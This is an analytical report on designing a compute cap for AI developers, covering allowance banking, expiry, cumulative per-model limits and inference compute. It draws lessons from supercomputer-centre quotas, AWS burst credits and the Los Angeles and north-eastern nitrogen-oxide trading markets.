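A saved allowance gives a developer permission to compute, but it still needs chips. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Suppose each performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that. In 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, one chip delivers

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

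A run of 20 units, or 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, therefore needs about 640,000 of them.

Astra's reported chip count offers a rough check on the estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that OpenAI trained Astra on about 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the GB200, a Grace Blackwell chip, as 2.53 H100-equivalents. On the assumptions above, 100,000 GB200s would deliver about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is not far from the estimate.

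The number of chips needed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second is about right for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI's documentation gives nearly twice that rate for 8-bit numbers. A developer that could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic would need about 325,000 chips for 20 units. Rules for a cap would have to state whether a less precise operation uses as much of an allowance as a more precise one.

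Alder would need about 79,000 chips to use 10 units over a year. If it owned only that many, it could use just 2.5 units in a 90-day run and 7.4 in a nine-month run, however many allowances it had saved. Saved allowances are therefore dangerous only if the developer has, or can get, many more chips than it needs to use its annual allocation.

A cap binds when developers would otherwise use more compute than it allows, so they are likely to have more chips than they can use when it takes effect. If the cap covers all computing, they would have to leave the extra chips idle, sell them or rent them to somebody outside the system. If it covers only training, they would probably use the extra chips to serve customers, and could switch them back to training once they had saved enough allowances.

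Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half were serving customers, the reserve would be 870,000, more than a 20-unit run would need. Completing the run in three months would require turning off most of ChatGPT, which would be ruinous, but OpenAI could spread it over nine months and divert only about a quarter of those chips. Some of the chips would be hard to divert. Epoch AI notes that developers may have no control over the chips that their cloud partners use to serve their models, and chips set up for customers may lack the fast connections that a large training run needs.

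Developers could also rent the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025. A 20-unit run would take about 3 per cent of the world total for 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that a single Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s.

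Hardware will soon be even less of an obstacle. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online for OpenAI's next models. If these are also Grace Blackwells, they could complete a 30-unit run in about 90 days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. At roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, that is 45 units a month, so the site could use all 35 of Alder's units in under four weeks.

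These plans assume no cap. Under a lasting cap, developers would order fewer chips and old ones would wear out, so the surplus of chips would be largest in the first years, when companies had saved the fewest allowances. By the time they had saved many, there might be fewer spare chips to use them on. A cap on training alone would lose much of this protection, because the number of chips serving customers could keep growing.

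### The incentive to wait for better algorithms

Saved allowances support more effective compute as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, an allowance saved for two years supports 3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective compute as when it was issued. Alder's 20-unit run in the third year would equal a 180-unit run at the first year's efficiency. To cancel this gain, a regulator would have to cut saved allowances by two-thirds each year.

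The threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress is an assumption, and estimates vary enormously. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, though it disputes what they measure. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about tenfold, counting better data and post-training (the later stages that shape a model's behaviour), with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low end, with only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the high end. Two years of saving would multiply an allowance's effect by 2.6 on Gundlach's estimate, by 100 on Epoch AI's best guess and by 3,600 on MIRI's.

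MIRI's figure is almost certainly too high for a record-breaking run. It measures how quickly compute requirements fall for matching an existing level of capability, and developers who are catching up can learn from existing models. Gundlach's figure leaves out improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress.

A cap might also slow the improvement. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If other advances also help more in larger runs, part of the measured progress came from making runs larger, and progress would slow once a cap stopped them growing. But new methods would then also help more in one large run from saved allowances than in many small ones. Alder would meanwhile have less compute for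 the experiments that produce new methods.

Developers already face a choice between starting now and waiting. Suppose one wants the best model it can have by a fixed date, and keeps the chips and methods it starts with. A run of T years gets chip time in proportion to T. If methods improve threefold a year and chips get 1.35 times better for the money, starting T years before the date means working with tools that are worse by a factor of 4.05ᵀ. The best length is the one that makes

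T / 4.05ᵀ

as large as possible, which is T = 1/ln 4.05, or about 8.6 months. That is also Epoch AI's median estimate of the longest run worth making. With a tenfold yearly gain in methods, the best length would be less than five months.

In this calculation, a developer that waits loses chip time, because it cannot save idle hours for later. Banking changes the choice for a developer that has plenty of chips but few allowances. It can wait a year, keep all its allowed FLOP and use them with better methods. The same is true the year after, so it has a reason to start only if it needs a model or fears competitors.

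Competitors give it a strong one. Suppose Birch puts its 10 units into one model every year while Alder saves half its own for two years, and both have the same methods. In units of first-year effective compute, they can train models of these sizes:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5 | 15 | 180 |
| Birch | 10 | 30 | 90 |

Alder spends two years with half of Birch's effective compute and then has twice as much. If methods improve threefold a year, a factor of two is worth 7.6 months of progress, so Alder is 7.6 months behind for two years and then 7.6 months ahead. Once Alder has used up its saved allowances, the two are level again. If methods improve tenfold a year, the lead lasts only 3.6 months. Faster progress makes Alder's big model more capable but also lets Birch catch up sooner.

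This is a poor choice for an ordinary business, and OpenAI's behaviour suggests that developers agree. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to spend time on a larger GPT-5 because of strong market pressure. A company could reduce the disadvantage of waiting by copying what its rivals had learned. However, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* expresses doubt that copying favours developers with less compute, since the leaders can copy too, and notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

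Saving allowances is more attractive to a developer that expects a particular level of capability to be decisive. A seven-month lead might be worth two bad years if it meant being first to build AI that could do AI research. Governments and companies with enough money to go without customers for a while might reason the same way. The market would discourage most developers from hoarding, but not those a cap was most meant to restrain.

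### Why expiry alone does not limit a model's size

If allowances expired at the end of each year, developers could not bank them, but a developer could still use several years' allowances on one model, because a training run can continue past the end of the year. If Alder starts in July and finishes the following June, it can use 10 units before the new year and 10 after it, which allows the same 20-unit run as saving half its allowances for two years. Any 8.6-month run that starts after mid-April will continue into the next year, so developers would often do this without intending to evade the cap.

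The run does not have to be continuous. Developers regularly save a copy of a model's parameters, called a checkpoint, so that they can resume after a fault. Alder could stop in December, keep the checkpoint for six months and then resume training. A partly trained model is a store of past compute. It has one advantage over saved allowances for a developer that distrusts the regulator, because the regulator can cancel allowances but can undo the training only by destroying the model.

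Unlike a saved allowance, a checkpoint loses value as training methods improve, because the FLOP in it came from older methods. Suppose Alder puts 10 units a year into the same model for three years, training efficiency triples each year, and effective compute adds up. The total is 10 + 30 + 90 = 130 first-year units. Starting afresh in the third year with only that year's allowances would give Alder 90. Banking all three years' allowances and using them in the third year would have given it 30 × 9 = 270.

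So expiry does help. If Alder kept training the same model for ever, its effective compute would approach

A × g / (g − 1)

where A is the current year's allocation and g is the yearly gain. That is 1.5 times a single year's allocation when g is 3, and only 1.1 times when g is 10. If g is 1.6, as Gundlach estimates, it is about 2.7 times. Expiry works best when algorithms improve quickly, because old training then counts for little.

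The formula probably understates what Alder could keep. If much of the progress comes from better data, a developer can train an old model on the new data without losing what it has already learned. It can also use the old model to teach a new one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3 per cent of the compute. Alder could spend its expiring allowances each December on a teacher model or synthetic data, and use the results in January.

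### A limit over the model's whole training history

To close the gap that expiry leaves, a per-run limit has to count everything that went into the model since its first parameters, including training in earlier years and by other companies:

compute so far = compute of the starting model + compute added since.

Suppose each model is limited to 2 units. If Alder trains a model with 1.5 units in December, it can add only 0.5 to that model in the new year. If Alder starts from a model that Birch has published, the units already used to train that model count toward the limit. If Alder had 35 units of saved, purchased and borrowed allowances, it could train 17 models at the limit but none beyond it.

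A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies on limits of this kind and has no tradeable allowances. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, while smaller runs would need neither. The ban is drastic, since Alder's usual largest run is a hundred times the limit and Astra is about a thousand times the limit. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training is dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They would enforce it by tracking AI chips and checking what their owners use them for.

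The European Union's AI Act already counts compute cumulatively over a model's training when applying its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in a released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. It also recommends that developers notify the regulator when they decide how much compute a model will get, typically three to four weeks before training starts. Under a cap, this would give the regulator time to compare a planned run with the limit and with the developer's account.

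Erben and colleagues warn that the idea of a single training run is becoming ambiguous, because developers update models continually, merge them and train them on each other's output. This makes compute harder to count, especially when a student model is distilled from a teacher. If all the teacher's compute counted towards the student's total, anyone who trained on a little text from a frontier model could exceed the limit. If none of it counted, Alder could move most of an old model's value into a new one using a few per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that any fixed definition gives developers a reason to look for designs that comply only on paper.

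Comparing two estimates of each run's compute would catch some cheating. One comes from the number of chips and how long they ran, and the other from the size of the model and the amount of data. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both, and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because the regulator would have to keep cutting the limit to offset them. After two years, it would have to cut Alder's 2-unit limit to about 0.22 if algorithms improved threefold a year, and to 0.02 at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. Scher and colleagues accept that models at their limit will grow more capable, which is one reason they would also restrict research into AI algorithms. That is far more intrusive than a compute cap, and most supporters of a cap would probably prefer to lower the limit regularly and accept some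 growth in capability.

The limit would be hard to lower once many companies had built products near it. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok-3, to February 2025 and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the European threshold twice a year and suggest, as one option, tying it to the largest known run, for instance at a tenth of its size. That makes sense for choosing which models to examine, but a limit set that way would rise whenever somebody trained a larger model.

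A per-run limit also doesn't cover the compute a developer uses to run a model after training. Reasoning models do better when they work on a question for longer, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Erben and colleagues say that this has weakened the link between training compute and capability. If Alder used 2 units on training, it could use its other 33 to run the finished model more intensively than anyone had before, perhaps to do AI research. To prevent that, the regulator would need a separate limit on how much of its total a developer could use in a month, whether for training or for running models.

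## Time-limited compute quotas at supercomputer centres and in the cloud

Public supercomputer centres and cloud companies have long rationed computing time, and they have had to decide whether users may save unused time or overdraw. They ration for fairness and to keep their machines busy, not for safety. Most centres let unused time expire. This stops users from accumulating several years' hours, but many wait and then rush to use their time before the deadline. Amazon limits how much a user can save, so users can run short bursts of heavy computing but must pay extra for long ones.

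### How the centres grant time

The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs two "leadership" facilities, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at Argonne near Chicago, for calculations too large for ordinary machines. Researchers apply for node-hours, each an hour's use of one of the thousands of linked computers (nodes) in a supercomputer. The INCITE programme awards up to 60 per cent of the time after scientific peer review, in grants that run from January to December (INCITE 2025). The ALCC programme awards 30 per cent to work that fits DOE's mission, in grants that run from July to June. The facilities' managers give out the other 10 per cent throughout the year.

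DOE also limits how much compute one ALCC project can request, which works somewhat like a holding limit. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* sets the maximum request on Frontier, the Oak Ridge supercomputer, at 2 million of the 20 million node-hours available.

A third DOE centre, NERSC in California, serves thousands of scientists. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2015), in *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing*, interviewed 15 people who used or ran its machines. They describe compute time as a virtual currency. Members of a project share a yearly grant, the centre deducts each job from it, and a user can move a job up the queue by having twice as much time deducted. Projects often receive less than they request, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. One scientist who asked for 62 million hours and received 50 million concluded that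 the request should have been for 75 million.

A project with plenty of hours may still have to wait for a machine. The number of processors is fixed, so saved hours can lengthen the queue but can't push total use above the machine's capacity. AI developers under a cap might well have spare chips, and then no physical limit would stop them from using many saved allowances at once.

### Expiry and the rush to spend

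INCITE and ALCC grants expire at the end of their year, and NERSC's *Allocation Year Transition* confirms that balances there do not carry over either. Allcock, Rich and colleagues report in *Experience and Practice of Batch Scheduling on Leadership Supercomputers at Argonne* that, as a result, users were "hoarding" their hours until late in the year, and the rush made everyone wait much longer.

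The centres therefore take back some unused time early. Under the *Pullback Policy* at Argonne's ALCF, an INCITE project that has used less than 10 per cent of its grant by 1 May can lose up to 30 per cent of the unused balance. If it is still below 10 per cent on 1 September, it can lose up to 75 per cent. Staff decide each case in discussion with the project's leaders.

The DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets new ALCC rules for the 2026 allocation year, so that projects will pace their use. For example, a project with a million node-hours that has used 200,000 by 1 November loses 15 per cent of the remaining 800,000, or 120,000. If it has used 400,000 in total by 1 March, it loses another 120,000, a quarter of the 480,000 it has left.

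NERSC compares each project's usage with the project's own plan and removes half of any shortfall (NERSC, 2024), so a project that planned to use 2,500 node-hours in a quarter but used 1,000 loses 750. A project that planned from the start to compute in the autumn loses no hours by waiting until then. If too many projects plan to use their time in the same quarter, NERSC can see the problem early and talk to them.

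Near the end of the first quarter of 2024, more than half of NERSC's projects had used less than 8 per cent of their time, and more than a fifth had used none. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* gives figures for the rest of the year, based on grants of time on graphics processors:

| Date in 2024 | Projects on pace to use at least 90% of their grant by year's end | Projects that had already used 90% |
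|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 27.0% | 7.3% |
| 1 July | 36.3% | 14.1% |
| 1 October | 39.7% | 23.9% |

Teams that use their quota slowly aren't always hoarding it. One scientist told Chen and colleagues that the number of simulations in a year depended on how long each took to manage, not how long it took to run. Nobody can tell from a usage log whether a team is still writing its software or deliberately waiting, and a regulator would have the same trouble with AI developers' accounts.

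Australian centres use shorter periods. On Gadi, the supercomputer of the National Computational Infrastructure (NCI) in Canberra, projects forfeit unused time at the end of each quarter. The Sydney Informatics Hub, which helps researchers use the machine, warns that unused time also counts against later applications to the national merit scheme. If a project expects to have time left over, the Hub encourages it to give that time up early in the quarter so that others can use it.

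The Pawsey centre in Western Australia has the same rule, and its *Allocation Results and Administration* explains why. Excess demand at the end of the calendar year used to cause long delays, so Pawsey now splits a grant of a million units into four quarterly budgets of 250,000 and carries nothing over. Users still face deadlines, but they can lose at most a quarter of their grant at each one.

### Overdrafts at the centres

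Argonne lets projects exceed their grants, which it calls "overburn", partly to reward those that start early. Allcock and colleagues describe an early version, which applied in the third quarter of the allocation year. A project that had used up its grant could keep running large jobs (those needing at least a fifth of the machine) at normal priority until it had used 200 per cent of its grant. Projects that had saved their hours gained nothing from the rule. Argonne suspended it in the fourth quarter so that latecomers would not have to compete with projects that had already used up their grants.

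On Mira, then Argonne's main supercomputer, overburn accounted for about 20 per cent of the computing between April 2013 and January 2017, and use was heaviest from July to September. Overburn was therefore popular, but these figures don't measure how much it reduced the rush. ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy* now allows overburn during the first 11 months but stops it at 125 per cent of a project's allocation. After that, the project's jobs mostly run at low priority, when the machine has room.

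Overburn differs from borrowing because Argonne does not deduct the extra hours from the next year's grant. It gives away time that other projects have left idle. The Swedish centre NSC lets projects use up to 1.5 times their allocation because most of a supercomputer's costs are fixed, so unused time is wasted, according to its page *The hard limit for how much computing time a project may use*. NSC needs the limit because jobs that start on a quiet Sunday evening can run for up to seven days and block more urgent work during the week.

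The centres withdraw hours from slow projects so that busier ones can use them, and the machine does as much computing as before. If a regulator trying to limit AI reissued unused allowances in the same way, it would move compute towards the developers that already used the most. To reduce total use, it would have to cancel the unused allowances.

### Amazon's burst credits

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out small virtual computers called burstable instances for work such as running a website that is quiet most of the day. The customer pays for a low baseline level of processing, and the instance accumulates credits whenever it runs below that level. One credit lets one virtual processor run at full speed for a minute.

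AWS's *Key concepts for burstable performance instances* lists the rates. A model called the t3.nano has two virtual processors and a baseline of 5 per cent, so it earns

2 × 0.05 × 60 = 6 credits an hour.

Its balance can't exceed 144 credits, which is a day's earnings, and AWS discards anything it earns beyond that.

In standard mode, which doesn't allow overdrafts, a t3.nano with a full credit balance can run at full speed, 20 times its baseline rate, for about 76 minutes, because it uses 120 credits an hour while earning 6. AWS then slows it to the baseline. Over any 30 days, it can use only about 3 per cent more credits than it earns.

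In unlimited mode, the customer can overdraw. AWS's *Unlimited mode examples for burstable instances* (2026) describes a t3.nano that has saved 122 credits and then runs at full speed for five hours. Two processors running for 300 minutes need 600 credits, which come from four places:

| Source of the credits | Credits | Equivalent in an allowance market |
|---|---|---|
| Earned during the burst | 30 | Current allowances |
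| Saved beforehand | 122 | Banking |
| Overdrawn, then repaid from later earnings | 144 | Borrowing |
| Overdrawn and paid for in money | 304 | Price ceiling |

The four sources match the terms in the rule for Alder's largest run, with credits bought from AWS replacing allowances bought from Birch. The borrowed credits cost nothing, because the instance later sits idle for a day and earns them back. *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* lists a charge of $0.05 per processor-hour on Linux for the rest, so those 304 credits cost about 25 cents.

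AWS will sell any number of credits at that price, so it is a hard ceiling, although customers can't trade credits and there is no market price for it to cap. The 144-credit maximum no longer limits the burst, and the instance can run at full speed for as long as the customer pays. According to AWS's *Unlimited mode concepts for burstable instances*, a T3 instance running continuously at full speed would cost about 1.5 times as much as an ordinary one of the same size. That is enough to move heavy users to a different product, but it would do little to deter a developer that badly wanted a larger model.

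If a customer shuts down an instance before repaying its borrowed credits, AWS immediately adds them to the bill. The payment fully compensates AWS for the processing, but if the borrowing had breached a compute cap, payment could not undo the breach.

### Small balances and deadlines

Until 2017, AWS credits on an earlier type of instance expired after 24 hours. AWS (2017) dropped that rule when it launched unlimited mode, but the maximum balance still prevents customers from saving more than a day's earnings. Customers with a full balance lose new credits, which puts some pressure on them to spend, but they reach that point at different times, so there is no common deadline to cause a rush.

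Alder could pool a whole year's allowances because they all arrived at once. If its 10 units had instead arrived evenly through the year, and it could never hold more than one day's worth, a 90-day run could have used at most 91 days' allowances, or about 2.5 units. If Alder could hold a month's worth, which would cause fewer problems when a run failed or started late, the maximum would have been about 3.3 units. Both are far below the 10 units it could use from one annual allocation.

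A small balance prevents a large run only if the run has to be quick. Alder could still put 10 units into one model by training it all year. Argonne's users do something similar. No job there may run for more than 24 hours, so they save a checkpoint and continue from it in the next job. Amazon's limit applies to each instance, so a customer who wants more credits can rent more instances. A compute cap would need a holding limit to prevent the same thing.

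The University of Kentucky's *Constraints on Allocations* describes a plan to limit monthly use rather than saving. Users could carry hours forward or draw on future ones, but could use no more than about twice their normal monthly amount in any month. Alder could then put six months' allowances, or 5 units, into a 90-day run. That is twice as much as a one-day balance would allow, but Alder would not lose allowances whenever its chips were idle.

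MARCC, a computing centre at Johns Hopkins University, gradually reduces the past use that counts against a group's quota, so it needs no deadline for using hours. If a group uses 50,000 of its 100,000 hours, the amount counted against it halves roughly every week, to 25,000 and then 12,500. The group can never have more than 100,000 hours available, which is about ten days' use at the fastest rate it could sustain.

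Strict expiry can also penalise efficiency. In *NERSC AY 2026 DOE Mission Science Allocation Award*, Austregesilo (2025) told colleagues on a physics project that they had used only 86,000 of their 200,000 node-hours that year, after improving how their software ran. NERSC gave them 50,000 for 2026. Austregesilo only assumed that their low use was part of the reason, but a group that believes this has little reason to save computing time. AI developers would have the same incentive to waste allowances if unused ones expired and the next year's allocation depended on past use.

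### Why operators can enforce their rules

Gadi's job scheduler checks whether a project has enough units for each job. Sydney Informatics Hub's *Accounting* gives the example of a job that needs 19,200 units when the project has fewer than 1,000 left. The scheduler holds the job until the project obtains more units or requests less computing. AWS measures use to the millisecond and slows down an instance in standard mode when its credits run out.

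In both cases, the organisation that sets the quota also owns the machine and measures its use. It can refuse a computation before it starts, without relying on users' reports or going to court. A government enforcing a compute cap would usually have to rely on developers' records and audits, and might discover a violation only after the developer had trained the model. Under a treaty, it would also need access to data centres in other countries. The government could require cloud companies to refuse jobs that exceeded a developer's allowances, but this would not cover developers that own their chips. The cloud companies would also lose revenue from every job they refused.

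Direct control did not stop Argonne's users from gaming the rules. Jobs there gain priority as they wait, so some users submitted dummy jobs and put them on hold until they had something to run, in effect banking places in the queue. Others requested the whole machine for five minutes, because such requests gained priority quickly, then changed the request to a small 12-hour job just before it started. Allcock and colleagues call this an "arms race". Argonne closed both loopholes by changing its scheduling software. A regulator might have to amend a law, and developers could keep using the loophole in the meantime.

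## Two smog markets: one without banking, one with limits on it

An air pollution regulator doesn't own the power stations it regulates, so it can't delay their work until the owner finds more allowances. It has to rely on prices, penalties and expiry dates. The two American smog markets that ruled out or limited banking both covered nitrogen oxides. In Los Angeles, unused allowances expired. In 2000 the price of allowances there rose 25-fold in a year, and the regulator took the power stations out of the market. The north-eastern states let firms save allowances but discounted them once the total saved grew large. Emissions there stayed below the cap every summer, but firms never used enough of their savings to test the discount. Under a compute cap, the same discount would make a very large training run only slightly smaller.

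### One-year credits in Los Angeles

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) opened in 1994 and covered more than 350 power stations, refineries and factories. The regional regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District (AQMD), gave them free allowances, called credits, each permitting one pound of nitrogen oxide emissions in a specific year. It planned to cut emissions from 105 tons a day to 27 by 2003. The rules allowed banking only through two overlapping compliance cycles (Wyman 2007, *RECLAIM*).

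South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001) explains how the market's two compliance cycles worked. The regulator randomly assigned each firm to a cycle running from January to December or from July to June, and firms could buy and use credits from either cycle. A power station on the calendar-year cycle could cover its emissions from January to June 2000 with credits that expired that June, and save its own for the autumn. This let it shift its use of credits by a few months, but it couldn't keep any credit past its expiry date.

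The regulator hoped that staggered deadlines would prevent the price swings that occur when every credit expires on the same day. Staggering might also have eased the rush to use expiring hours at the supercomputer centres, but it does not help in a shortage that lasts longer than the overlap.

### The price jump of 2000

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the market in a 2002 evaluation subtitled *Lessons in Environmental Markets and Innovation*. It gives these average prices for credits traded in the year they covered:

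| Year | Price per ton |
|---|---|
| 1994 | $26 |
| 1996 | $154 |
| 1998 | $451 |
| 1999 | $1,827 |
| 2000 | $45,609 |

Some credits sold for as much as $90,000 a ton in 2000. South Coast AQMD's report gives that year's average as about $39,000 in one place and over $45,000 in another, but either figure is a more than twentyfold rise.

Prices started so low because the regulator had issued too many credits. Southern California was in recession when the market was designed, and firms could base their allocations on their best earlier years. The supply of credits exceeded actual emissions by 58 per cent in 1994 and by 40 per cent in 1995. With credits so cheap, few firms installed pollution controls, and many power companies cancelled equipment they had ordered. The regulator's models had predicted a price of about $11,000 by 1999.

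The allocations shrank every year, and by 1999 they had almost fallen to the level of emissions. During the California electricity crisis, in the summer of 2000, drought in the Pacific Northwest cut the supply of hydroelectric power, and Los Angeles power companies started up old, dirty boilers to replace it. They could afford almost any price for credits, because California's newly deregulated electricity market paid every generator the price of the highest bid it accepted. Power producers had about 14 per cent of the year's credits but made 67 per cent of the purchases, by volume, of those expiring in December.

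Other firms could not respond quickly. EPA found that installing controls usually took 18 to 36 months, so a firm that wanted them running in 2000 had to order them by about 1998. The regulator's audit that year reported that installations were far behind schedule, but EPA's researchers found no corrective action afterward. Poor information made matters worse. When one buyer asked three brokers for quotes, market participants thought there were three buyers. Several firms told EPA that this incident alone had helped push up the price.

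Emissions in 2000 were 20,491 tons, against allocations of 17,197. Two power stations caused about three-quarters of the excess. The ban on banking didn't prevent a summer peak, because a firm could use a whole year's credits in the hottest months, much as Alder could use a whole year's allowances on one training run.

Banking would almost certainly have prevented the price jump. The unused credits from 1994 and 1995 came to about 25,000 tons, more than seven times the shortfall in 2000. Firms would have held on to credits, raising prices in the early years, and some might have installed pollution controls sooner. But most of the unused credits existed because the regulator had issued too many, not because firms had cut emissions. If firms had saved them, the result would have been more smog later. A compute regulator is likely to misjudge demand at first too, so it would be wise not to let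 developers bank the first year's allowances until it knows whether it has issued too many.

### A fee in place of trading

In May 2001 the regulator removed power stations from the market and required them to install controls on a fixed schedule. A power station that exceeded its allocation paid a fee of $7.50 a pound, or $15,000 a ton, about a third of the average price in 2000. The regulator set up a reserve of emission cuts from other sources to offset the excess. After the change, the price of credits for the remaining firms fell below the fee, and EPA found evidence that the price was close to the cost of installing controls.

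Some of the firms and brokers EPA interviewed thought the regulator should have left the market alone, since high prices were already leading firms to order equipment. Environmental groups complained that firms had never planned ahead because they expected the regulator to rescue them. Both complaints have some merit. The regulator did step in, and it first helped the firms whose demand had caused the shortage.

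Compute allowances that expired every year could have similar price swings. The price could rise sharply when a new method made large runs more attractive, and fall to nearly nothing if developers had spare allowances in December, as Europe's carbon price did in 2007. In a shortage, the most desperate buyers might well be the largest developers, because their hundreds of millions of users would complain if the service slowed down. A government that exempted them, as Los Angeles exempted its power stations, would be exempting the firms the cap was mainly meant to limit. It would also have trouble offsetting their extra compute, unless it bought back other developers' allowances.

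### Discounting a large bank in the north-east

The NOx Budget Program began in May 1999 and eventually covered nine north-eastern states and the District of Columbia. It applied only from May to September, when smog forms. *NOx Trading Programs*, a summary table of the rules, puts the first summer's cap at 219,000 tons, less than half the 490,000 tons the same sources emitted in 1990.

Firms could bank allowances from one summer to the next. The states feared that firms would save allowances for several years and use them all in one hot summer, so they adopted a rule called progressive flow control. EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) explains and evaluates the rule.

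After each summer, EPA added up the allowances that all firms had saved. If the bank exceeded 10 per cent of the region's budget (its cap for one season), the rule applied the following summer. Each firm could use a share of its saved allowances at full value, where

share at full value = 0.1 × budget / bank.

It had to hand in two of the others for each ton of emissions. The states chose 10 per cent after estimating how much extra fuel the region's power stations might burn if nuclear plants were out of service.

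Suppose the budget is 100 and the bank is 25. The share of savings usable at full value is 10/25, or 0.4. A firm with 10 saved allowances can use 4 at full value and 6 at half value, covering 4 + 3 = 7 tons. If every firm used all its savings that summer, the 25 allowances would cover 17.5 tons, and emissions would exceed the budget by 17.5 per cent instead of 25.

In general, once the rule applies, the largest possible excess is

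budget/20 + bank/2.

Each additional allowance in the bank raises the possible excess by half a ton, however large the bank already is. A bank of 100 would allow an excess of 55 tons. Flow control makes a burst of emissions smaller and more expensive, but it sets no maximum.

### Three summers under the discount

The bank exceeded the threshold after the very first season, partly because the states had rewarded early emission cuts with extra allowances. Flow control then applied in every remaining summer of the programme:

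| Summer | Allowances banked beforehand | Share usable at full value | Allowances handed in two for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43,585 | 50% | 1,822 |
| 2001 | 60,589 | 36% | 9,874 |
| 2002 | 78,746 | 27% | 14,809 |

If saved allowances had kept their full value, firms could have exceeded the 2002 budget of about 219,000 tons by 36 per cent. Flow control reduced the possible excess to about 23 per cent. Firms actually emitted less than the budget, and their bank of saved allowances grew to 94,163 by the end of the year.

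Firms gave up 26,505 allowances at half value even though there was no shortage. EPA attributed about 90 per cent of these to the programme ending. A new federal market was due to replace it in 2003, and the states would give firms nothing in exchange for certain old allowances, including all those issued in 1999. Firms used these at half value because they would soon be worth nothing. Many of the other two-for-one transactions were tiny, with a median of six allowances, and EPA suspects that looking for a cheaper alternative was not worth the effort.

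The same thing could happen under a compute cap. If a regulator announced that it would cancel banked allowances at the end of the year, developers would have a strong reason to use them first, even at a steep discount. Power companies could hand in old allowances for pollution they would have emitted anyway and keep the newer ones. A developer with idle chips might instead start a run it would otherwise have postponed or skipped. A regulator that plans to cancel saved allowances should therefore give little warning, or write the cancellation into the rules from the start.

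Flow control made saved allowances sell for about $150 to $250 less than new ones. A firm could avoid the two-for-one rule by selling its old allowances and buying new ones, since the discount applied only to allowances it handed in. In EPA's example, a firm that needs to cover one ton could sell two old allowances for $750 to $850 each, buy a new one for $1,000, and have $500 to $700 left over. Large power companies understood this better than factory owners. Industrial plants produced about 6 per cent of the emissions but handed in about a quarter of the discounted allowances that weren't about to become worthless.

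Summer emissions were well below the budget from the start. Firms handed in about 172,000 allowances in 1999, over a fifth less than the cap. At the power stations for which EPA had daily data, average emissions were about 30 per cent lower in 2002 than in 1997 and 1998, and emissions on the worst day fell by almost as much. EPA attributes most of the reduction to controls on coal-fired stations that run all the time, and concludes that flow control itself had little effect on emissions. Some analysts objected that the rule was not directly tied to the hot days that cause smog. EPA largely agreed, because a power station runs at full output on a 100-degree day whatever the season's discount.

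The federal market in sulphur dioxide is further evidence against the fear of bursts. Power companies could bank allowances without limit, and they saved heavily in the late 1990s, then drew down their savings over many years. But none could have gained a lasting advantage by emitting several years' worth of sulphur at once, as a developer might from one very large run.

### Later federal limits

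The federal market that began in 2003 also included flow control. Later federal programmes moved away from it towards limits on what each state or power station emits. EPA's *Ask CAMD* (2023), a webinar for power companies, describes the most recent versions.

Every market under the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, which limits pollution that blows from one state into another, has an assurance level for each state. In the 2023 version, this is 21 per cent above the state's budget, or higher in a year when its power stations burn unusually large amounts of fuel. If the state's emissions exceed that level, the companies responsible must hand in two extra allowances for each excess ton, making three in all. For example, a state with a budget of 100 tons that emits 131 is 10 tons over its assurance level of 121, so its companies owe 20 extra allowances. They owe these whether they covered the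 excess with saved allowances or with ones bought from another state.

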